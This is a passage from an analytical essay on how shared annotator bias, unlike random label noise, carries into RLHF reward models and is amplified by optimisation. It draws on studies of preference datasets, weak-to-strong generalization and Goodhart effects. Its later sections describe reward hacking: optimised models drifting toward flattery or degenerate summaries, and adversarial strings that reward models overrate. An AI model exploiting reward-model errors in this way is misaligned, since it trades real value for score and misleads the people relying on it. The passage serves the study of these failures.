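Suppose 60% of annotators rank "give the vaccine" first, "ask the parents" second and "withhold it" last. The other 40% rank "ask the parents" first, "withhold it" second and "give the vaccine" last. "Give the vaccine" averages 60% of the vote, winning 60% against each alternative. "Ask the parents" averages 70%, with 40% against "give the vaccine" and 100% against "withhold it". The reward model would therefore score "ask the parents" highest, although most annotators prefer to give the vaccine. If the developer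 first replaced the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, "give the vaccine" would come first. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda result favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics consider a bias towards blandness.

Changing the voting rule can't correct a bias that everyone shares. If every voter prefers one answer to another, standard voting rules, including Borda's, never rank the preferred answer lower, and a rule that did would be hard to call fair. This isn't a defect if the goal is to find out what people want now. In that case, aggregation can make the system fair to the people who voted, but it gives no reason to think their shared judgments are morally correct.

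People disagree about whether fairness is enough. David Estlund points out that a coin toss is also fair, yet few people would settle political questions that way. He concludes that democracy's authority depends partly on making better decisions than chance would. One reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, responds to what most people think best, whether or not they are right. This reply is stronger for an election than for a preference dataset, where the voters are usually paid annotators and the system will also serve many people who had no vote.

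## Do the datasets that train AI systems contain shared bias?

Unlike the vaccine example, in which a thousand annotators answered one question, preference datasets seldom collect many labels for each item. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a widely used public collection of 160,800 pairs of AI answers. For each pair, the dataset records only which answer one person chose and which they rejected, so no other annotators can outvote a careless or biased one.

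The labels are averaged later, when a developer fits one reward model to all the pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which has been used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a structured format such as a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that could detect only this difference would score the structured answer 0.64 higher, because $\sigma(0.64)$ is about 0.655. Since the pairs have different prompts and often different annotators, random errors tend to cancel across them, while a preference for lists that most annotators share accumulates.

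Datasets with one label per pair also keep biases that a majority vote would remove. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose the answer that saves more lives, and 40% the answer that avoids acting. If 101 annotators voted on each pair, the majority would favour saving more lives on about 98% of pairs, and the reward model would score that answer nearly 4 points higher. With one label per pair, 40% of the labels favour not acting, however large the dataset is, and the reward model scores saving more lives only about 0.4 points higher.

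Some moral datasets have several labels per item. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets, each with 3 to 8 labels for moral themes such as care and loyalty, but only 23 people supplied the labels. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained a model to predict each annotator's labels. Its score, which balances missed themes against false alarms, rose from 62.6 to 66.8 out of 100 when the model included a fixed leaning towards certain labels for each annotator. A more flexible description of each annotator raised it to 72.8. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from stable personal habits, and having the same 23 people label more tweets would not average those habits out.

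The version with fixed leanings can't reveal a bias that all 23 annotators share, because Ren and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the average leaning towards zero. This penalty in effect assumes that the average annotator is unbiased, so the model would treat any shared tendency as part of the tweets' meaning.

### Human labels and AI labels

Developers of leading commercial models publish little about their preference data, so it is hard to establish how much current training relies on human comparisons. Open projects show that AI feedback can replace much of the human feedback. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons for Tulu 3, a family of open models. A later stage of Tulu 3's training used tasks with checkable answers and no new preference labels. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and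 colleagues (2026) accept that human preference data may become less important as such methods spread, but consider the data still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

AI feedback does not remove shared bias. If a single model judges every pair, any consistent error it makes affects the whole dataset, with no other judges to offset it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared plain answers with versions rewritten to flatter the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

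### What published noise rates measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, to estimate how many labels are wrong in five common datasets.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
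| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| hh-rlhf | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The figure for hh-rlhf probably overstates the error. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of pairs, which suggests that the program examined each answer separately. If so, it may have counted a rejection as a mistake when a good answer was rejected for a better one. The three datasets with low figures include ratings on a scale, which don't depend on a second answer in this way.

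None of these percentages measures shared bias. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with what the rest of the data would predict. Like the models of annotator reliability described earlier, it uses the majority's habits as the standard, so if most annotators give harmful acts lower ratings, it is more likely to flag the labels of those who don't.

### What chosen answers have in common

Factual errors are a good place to look for shared bias, because few people dispute that annotators should catch them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had AI models write answers with different degrees of assertiveness. Annotators tended to overlook factual errors in answers that sounded confident. Sounding confident doesn't make a false statement true, so this is a bias even for someone who rejects every claim about omission bias.

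Flattery also seems to influence human choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views.

It is harder to tell whether people choose an answer because of a feature or because of something that accompanies it. In the Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then had an AI model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. Answers with jargon were chosen less often in this test than in the Skywork data. They may have been chosen more often in Skywork partly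 because they were better in other ways.

On average, people mildly disliked the five features. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote was −0.12, while the correlation with being chosen by the reward model was +0.36. On the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness, reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. A reward model's bias is therefore a poor measure of the bias in its dataset, because training can exaggerate a weak pattern.

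Revel and colleagues tried to isolate what hh-rlhf teaches by comparing two reward models. Developers had trained one on three other datasets and the second on those three plus hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer for 19 features, of which helpfulness and harmlessness were intended targets and the other 17, such as eloquence, were not. Revel and colleagues then fitted each model's rewards with

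$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \varepsilon$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if the answer has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ covers whatever is particular to pair $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the extra reward for feature $k$ when the other features stay the same.

For harmlessness, $\beta_k$ rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model's rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The dataset thus seems to have produced mostly the preferences its designers wanted, and to have weakened a preference for eloquence that came from the earlier data.

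Even so, the second model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Revel and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to noisy human labels. They also suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model interpret helpfulness and harmlessness in a similar way, which sometimes differs from the annotators' interpretation. If so, some of the 26% may be errors that the two models share.

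### Inconsistent annotators who lean one way

The most direct evidence of one-sided error comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. These ratings don't show how people choose between answers, but many annotators rated the same prompts, so groups of annotators can be compared.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

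$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as consistency. They split the annotators at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Across annotators, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

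Random noise alone should have given the two halves about the same average, but their averages differed. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would therefore not remove the influence of the inconsistent ones. A developer also could not easily screen them out beforehand, because age, politics, education and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

Mean ratings from the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators differ by 13.19 points. If the halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, rather than the more than 13 points stated in the paper's summary.

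Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The researchers report that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts. If that percentage counts both sets of changes, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would probably also change between two halves chosen at random.

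The test can't show whether the inconsistent annotators are too lenient or the consistent ones too strict. A bias that both groups share would shift both averages equally, so it wouldn't change the gap between them.

Careful judgment may also look like inconsistency in the ratio. One prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and another asks for an account of children abusing a cat over several days, including its injuries. In a separate test, Ghafouri and colleagues treat the second prompt as clearly more harmful. But an annotator who rates them 40 and 90 has a higher variance within the theme, and a lower average, than one who rates both 90. Part of the 13-point gap could come from annotators who distinguish between degrees of harm.

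Other results in the paper look more like random noise. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated three pairs of prompts that were worded differently but meant nearly the same thing, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. It's unclear from the percentage alone whether one wording shifted most annotators' ratings in the same direction.

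### Biases that come with the job

The way a developer organises annotators' work can also give them a shared bias. Everyone on a project usually reads the same instructions. If those describe the harm an answer can do but not the harm of refusing to help, annotators with quite different morals may all favour refusals. An interface that requires a choice records a preference even when the annotator is unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. They also warn that time pressure encourages people to judge by superficial features. Annotators in a hurry may well rely on the same ones.

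When annotators come from a narrow group, an attitude common in that group can become a shared bias in their labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom for four of their five human tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sebastin Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models for language processing disproportionately match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

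Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a further cause, the annotator's state of mind. Their hypothesis is that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability of choosing such an answer, $f$ the share of labels that people give under strain and $\delta$ the change that strain causes. The overall probability is then

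$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the probability of one answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Correlation between annotators doesn't change this shift, but with a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All these values are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF annotators, and that it is not yet known whether strain changes their choices. Their planned pilot study would examine the emotional style of Tulu 3's answers after successive stages of training. It could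 test whether their measures of style work but could not show that annotators' strain caused the style.

### The missing study of moral bias

No published study appears to have measured omission bias or scope insensitivity directly in a preference dataset. To do so, researchers would have to write new pairs in mirrored frames, keep the style of the two answers the same, and give them to annotators under the conditions of a real labelling project. Searching hh-rlhf for answers that recommend acting or waiting would not be enough, because those answers also differ in length, confidence and content.

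Suppose that doing nothing leads to outcome X in the first frame and outcome Y in the second. Let $V$ be the extra reward that annotators' choices imply for X over Y, and $w$ the extra reward for recommending inaction. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of annotators who choose inaction in the two frames, the Bradley–Terry formula gives $p_1 = \sigma(w+V)$ and $p_2 = \sigma(w-V)$. Reversing $\sigma$ and adding the two results eliminates $V$:

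$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right]$$

In the invented deer example, 70% of annotators did nothing in one frame and 60% did nothing in the other. That makes $w$ about 0.63 and $V$ about 0.22, so the bonus for inaction would be nearly three times the preference between the outcomes. With 800 different annotators in each frame, chance alone would rarely move the sum of the two shares more than 5 percentage points from 100%.

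Testing for scope insensitivity requires a different design, in which the number of people affected varies between prompts, because two answers to the same prompt usually concern the same number. One group of annotators could choose between a cheap rescue plan and a more effective, expensive one for 20 people, while another group makes the same choice for 200. If the share choosing the expensive plan hardly rises, the labels underweight the number of people. Each annotator should see only one prompt, since people who see both numbers usually correct for the difference.

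## What does a reward model learn from random noise, and what from shared bias?

We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate what a reward model would learn from a known amount of omission bias, even without a measurement of that bias in preference datasets. Suppose acting is better than not acting by 0.5 units of reward on some question. Annotators who make no errors would choose the answer that recommends acting 62% of the time, because $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62. The formula assumes that people waver when two answers are close in reward, so even these annotators would sometimes disagree.

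We can corrupt these labels in two ways. In the noisy dataset, a fifth of the labels flip at random, perhaps because annotators click the wrong button. Acting still wins, with 57% of the labels. In the biased dataset, no labels flip at random, but every annotator gives inaction a bonus of 0.8 units. This turns acting's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.3, so inaction wins with 57% of the labels.

| | No errors | Noisy dataset | Biased dataset |
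|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour acting | 62% | 57% | 43% |
| Learned lead of acting over inaction | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Two random annotators disagree | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| 95% range of the learned lead, 100 labels | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.10 to 0.69 | −0.70 to 0.10 |
| 95% range of the learned lead, 10,000 labels | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.34 | −0.34 to −0.26 |

Annotators disagree equally often in the two spoiled datasets, so a developer who checked only agreement would think them equally good. With 100 labels, either dataset might by chance rank either answer first. With 10,000 labels, the noisy dataset almost certainly ranks the answers correctly, while the biased one almost certainly reverses them.

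### Why random flips keep the order

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers acting, and $e$ the probability that the label flips. A label favours acting if the annotator prefers acting and the label doesn't flip, which has probability $p(1-e)$, or if the annotator prefers inaction and the label does flip, which has probability $(1-p)e$. The sum is

$$p' = e + (1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

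$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $e = 0.2$, the majority's margin over one half shrinks to 60% of its former size, from about 12 percentage points to 7. The majority stays on the same side while $e$ is below one half, because the factor $1-2e$ is positive. At one half, each label is equally likely to go either way, and above it the majority reverses. Noise also increases the number of labels needed for a given confidence, roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, which here means nearly three times as many.

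Flips also shrink the learned rewards, and larger leads shrink proportionally more. A true lead of 0.5 becomes 0.30, while a true lead of 3 becomes 1.22. The learned lead can't exceed 1.39, however large the true lead is, because the better answer never gets more than 80% of the labels.

This uneven shrinking can change the order of answers that annotators don't compare directly. Suppose answer A is truly 4.2 units better than answer C, and answer B is truly 4 units better than C. Annotators compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C, where M is an answer halfway between B and C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the reward model learns that A leads C by 1.33. It learns leads of 0.99 each for B over M and M over C, so it puts B 1.97 above C and ranks B over A.

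When comparisons are balanced, meaning every pair of answers appears equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their average share of the votes, the Borda score that Halpern and colleagues describe. Random flips don't change this ranking because they change every answer's average by the same formula.

### What a shared bias adds

Let $z$ be 1 for an answer that recommends inaction and 0 for any other answer, and let $b$ be the bonus that annotators give to inaction. They prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

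$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big([r(A) + b\,z(A)] - [r(B) + b\,z(B)]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r + bz$ in place of $r$. Unbiased annotators whose true reward was $r + bz$ would produce labels with the same probabilities. A reward model with enough data and the flexibility to represent $z$ therefore learns $r + bz$, and more labels only make its estimate of $b$ more precise. Balanced comparisons don't help, because the labels fit the formula perfectly.

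The bonus reverses the order only when acting is better by less than $b$, like the handicap on acting in the train and vaccine experiments. It cancels when both answers recommend acting or both recommend inaction. A dataset that rarely pairs an answer recommending action with one recommending inaction would contain little evidence of omission bias, and the reward model would also learn little from it about such choices.

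Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving an even split in the labels to 53% adds about 0.12 to the favoured answer's lead in reward. This hardly matters for one pair, but it can matter if the same shift recurs across many pairs, as the preference for lists did in the Skywork data.

The derivation assumes that every annotator has the same bias, but the result changes little without that assumption. If half the annotators have no bias and the other half give inaction a bonus of 1.6, inaction still gets most of the labels (56%). If instead half favour inaction by 0.8 and half favour acting by 0.8, acting gets 61%, almost the same as if nobody were biased.

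### When errors depend on the item

So far, every label has had the same chance of flipping, in either direction. Suppose instead that the labelling interface preselects the cautious answer, and hurried annotators sometimes leave it selected. If 30% of choices for acting are recorded as inaction, and 10% of choices for inaction are recorded as acting, acting gets only 47% of the labels. These errors are accidental, but together they act as a shared bias because most of them favour inaction.

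Labeling errors that are equally likely in either direction can still distort what a reward model learns if some items are harder than others. Suppose a unit of lives saved and a unit of better tone each deserve one unit of reward, and annotators compare pairs of answers that differ in only one of the two. They flip 40% of labels when the answers differ in lives saved, because the numbers are confusing, and 10% when they differ in tone. The reward model then learns a reward difference of only 0.19 for a unit of lives saved and 0.78 for a unit of tone. If it adds the two, it will prefer an answer that is half a unit better in tone but a full unit worse in lives saved. This looks like scope insensitivity, even though no annotator undervalues lives.

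The order within each pair is still right in this example, but it would reverse for any kind of item that annotators misread more than half the time.

### Experiments with noisy labels

The idea that neural networks tolerate bad labels owes much to experiments on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. The network still recognised 91% of new digits. The best network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, with 10 random labels per correct one, got 85% right.

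Networks learn by adjusting to small batches of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments from random labels in a batch go in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Networks still need more data when the labels are noisier, as we would expect from the formula for flips. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

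They also tried wrong labels that favoured particular digits, such as labelling many 4s as 9s, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, namely that networks tolerate a great deal of error as long as the right label remains the most common. A shared bias breaks that condition if it makes a wrong label the most common, and the experiment did not go beyond the point where right and wrong labels were equally common. The errors also depended only on which digit an image showed.

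Preference data tolerate less error than digit labels do. With ten possible digits, wrong labels can far outnumber correct ones, yet the correct digit can still be the most common label because the errors are spread across the other nine. When annotators choose between two answers, every error counts toward the same wrong answer, so the correct answer loses its majority once half the labels are wrong.

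Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on preference data from HelpSteer2, in which annotators had marked how much better one of two answers was on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They corrupted some of the labels, either by replacing them with random levels or by moving them one level up or down. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A score of 0.5 is chance.

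| Share of labels corrupted | Random levels | Shifts of one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Replacing labels with random levels damaged the reward model gradually until none of the correct labels were left. Even at 75% corruption, a label for a pair with a clear preference would be right about 57% of the time, wrong about 32%, and a tie otherwise, so the model could still learn from the majority.

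The shifts did almost no damage. Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic, but each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the shifts had no common direction and count as random noise here. They were also mild, because moving one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. (The scores vary by a few points without any clear pattern, so the 0.846 at full corruption is no sign that shifts help.)

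To test shared bias, the experimenters would have had to shift labels according to what the answers say, for example by moving each label one level towards the answer that recommends inaction. They say the model is robust because it learns thresholds, the cut-offs between one level of preference and the next. Those thresholds are the same for every pair, whichever answer recommends inaction, so they couldn't remove a bonus for inaction. An ordinary accuracy score might not reveal the problem, because a model that learned the bias would score better if annotators with the same bias had labelled the test pairs.

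### Do strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

A large language model learns a great deal before it sees any preference labels, and that knowledge may help it avoid reproducing errors in the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models as stand-ins for fallible annotators. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

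They trained a large model on a small model's labels and measured how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels it recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels scores 70%, the last has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when the labels came from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, large models usually recovered only about a tenth, and almost never more than a fifth.

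The large models agreed with the small models more often than the small models were right, so they must have copied some of their mistakes. But the largest models copied fewer mistakes than the mid-sized ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that small models' mistakes may be hard for large models to reproduce. They warn that human mistakes may be easier to reproduce, because large models learn from human text and become good at predicting what people will say. If models since GPT-4 predict people better, this warning applies more strongly to them.

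Further tests kept the number of errors fixed and changed only which examples were mislabeled. When the errors fell on random examples, the large model often kept improving throughout training, because it learned what the correct labels had in common and ignored the rest. When the errors fell on the longest examples, it quickly learned the errors too. Both sets of labels were equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have predicted what the model learned.

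Burns and colleagues ran a test with science questions that resembles learning from human labels that contain both random noise and shared bias. They trained a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the stronger model, so the stronger model could imitate it exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. They then added random errors to the labels. With enough data, the stronger model got back to about the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

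They also made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate by adding its answer to every question as someone's opinion. The average share of the gap recovered on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's error. It concludes mainly that the weak model's quality and the training objective limit the strong model, and it recommends not training the strong model too long on weak labels. In the 2023 experiments, large models with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before completing one pass through the data. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preference data, but they needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

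### When a model might not copy a shared bias

A model may fail to copy a bias that is harder to represent than the target. The tests with equal numbers of errors are good evidence for this because they changed little except the pattern of errors, but those errors were artificial. Omission bias doesn't seem hard to represent. To copy it, a reward model has to recognise whether an answer recommends acting, which is usually clear from the wording, whereas choosing the answer with fewer deaths requires comparing outcomes. Scope insensitivity is easier still, since the model only has to give numbers little weight. Both biases fit Yudkowsky's description of human errors as "compactly describable". Omission bias is probably harder to copy in cases like switching off a ventilator, where people disagree about what counts as an act.

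A reward model can also be affected by a bias it can't represent. Suppose labelers favor inaction, but a small reward model can't tell acting from inaction. If answers that recommend inaction usually contain more hedging, the model can learn to reward hedging instead. The bias would then also affect questions that don't involve a choice between acting and not acting.

The other possibility is that the model already has a better concept from its earlier training, and the labels only point to it. GPT-4's recovery of half the gap on language tasks supports this, though the internet text it learned from probably contained answers to similar questions. An image experiment suggests that such leaks aren't the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues used a weaker model's labels to train a simple classifier on top of models that had learned from images without labels. They recovered 42% of the gap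 in one version and 58% in another.

The evidence is much weaker for preferences, since the large models recovered only about a tenth of the gap. None of these experiments used moral errors that people share. Text on the internet includes arguments for saving the most lives, but also many people condemning harmful acts more than harmful omissions. A large model can therefore learn both what would minimise deaths and what most people would say. If annotators share omission bias, the concept of what most people would say fits their labels better, and its advantage grows with the amount of data.

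Developers can try to make a model rely more on its own concepts. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the supervisor's verdict was part of the question, however, average recovery was under 5%, and the results varied so much that the true average may have been zero. The term reinforces the model's existing answers, which helps only if they are closer to the target than the labels are.

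A model may keep a better concept internally even while its answers follow the flawed labels. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model was trained on the task and 78% after the model was trained on flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. The flawed training made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, but the researchers needed correct labels to extract them.

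## How much damage does a shared bias do once a system is optimised against it?

A biased reward model does harm only when a developer uses its scores to choose between answers, because the highest-scoring answer is more likely than most to have been scored too high.

The simplest way to optimise against a score is to have a language model write many answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is $r + bz$, as in the previous section, where $r$ is an answer's true value and $z$ is the feature that annotators overrate. For simplicity, assume that $z$ varies by degrees, like the amount of hedging in an answer, and that $r$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without any bias, the best of 100 answers has an expected true value of about 2.5. With $b = 1$, the chosen answer's expected true value falls to about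 1.8, and its expected $z$ is also about 1.8.

These figures come from a short formula. Let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.51 for 100 draws. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+b^2}$, so the winning score averages $m_n\sqrt{1+b^2}$. On average, $r$ makes up one part in $1+b^2$ of a high score and $bz$ makes up the rest, which gives

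$$E[r] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad E[z] = \frac{b\,m_n}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

Selecting with an unbiased score would take only 16 answers, instead of 100, to reach a true value of 1.8. More answers still help despite the bias, because $m_n$ keeps growing.

Random noise of the same size in the scores would reduce true value just as much, but more labels would shrink the noise and leave the shared bias $bz$ unchanged.

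### When the feature costs something

So far an answer could gain $z$ without losing $r$. Often it can't, because a sentence of praise takes up room that a correction could have filled. Let the correlation between $r$ and $z$ be $-\rho$. The expected true value of the winning answer becomes

$$E[r] = m_n\,\frac{1 - b\rho}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 - 2b\rho}}$$

When $b\rho$ exceeds 1, the highest-scoring answer has a negative expected true value, so it is worse on average than one picked at random. With $b = 2$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected true value of −0.31, and the best-scoring of 10,000 has −0.48. This can't happen with $b = 1$, because no correlation is stronger than 1, so a bias that mild slows improvement without reversing it.

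A fixed budget makes the switch abrupt. Suppose an answer has 100 words, each word of substance adds 1 to the score, and each word of praise adds $b$. At $b = 0.9$ the highest-scoring answer is all substance, and at $b = 1.1$ it is all praise. (In practice the tenth compliment probably adds less than the first, which would smooth this out.)

### Rare, very large errors

The other bad case is a rare but enormous error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a quirk that adds 20 points to its score without adding to its value. The table gives the expected true value of the highest-scoring answer in each case.

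| Answers to choose from | No bias | Independent bias, $b = 1$ | Trade-off, $b = 2$, $\rho = 0.6$ | Rare quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | −0.19 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.31 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.40 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | −0.48 | 1.50 |

The quirk hardly matters with ten answers. With 1,000, at least one answer usually has it, and that answer is chosen whatever its value. The figure recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten answers then have the quirk and the best of them is chosen.

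The recovery never comes if there is always a rarer and larger quirk to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this case using heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. The paper proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually brings true value back to the average of unselected answers. It calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, like a bell curve's, and true value has no upper limit, true value rises without limit.

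RLHF usually adjusts the language model to raise its average score, rather than keeping the best answer from a batch. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more of the answers that the original rarely gave. Developers hope the penalty keeps the model to answers that the reward model can score accurately.

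The KL penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds any number $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^3$. If a model gave answers with errors above 1,000 once in every 1,000 prompts, instead of once in a billion, its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Errors above a million, once in a million prompts, would produce the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003. In both cases, nearly all of the model's answers would be as good or bad as before. With bell-curve errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.1.

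Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked like a bell curve. They also searched for nonsense strings that the larger one would score highly. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so a higher-scoring one may exist.

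### Why true value falls anyway

Experiments show that more optimisation is not always better, although the theorems for light-tailed errors might seem to imply that it is. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries under penalties of different strengths. As they weakened the penalty to allow more optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Leo Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2023.

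Kwa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the assumption of independence, which they say "seems to be violated in practice". Answers with large errors may contain features that also make them worse.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true value doesn't repair the promise. Their counterexample is simple. True value follows a bell curve. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have an error with variance 4, and all other answers have no error at all. A score of 6 could come from an answer that is really worth 6, which is a one-in-a-billion event, or from a middling answer with a lucky error, which is more than a million times as likely. Almost every very high score therefore belongs to a middling answer. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of true value at 0. It should be 1, since the best of the middling answers need the least luck, but in either case selection stops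 helping.)

A moral bias could easily have this structure. If annotators judge familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly, unfamiliar proposals would get a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

### The dispute over item 20

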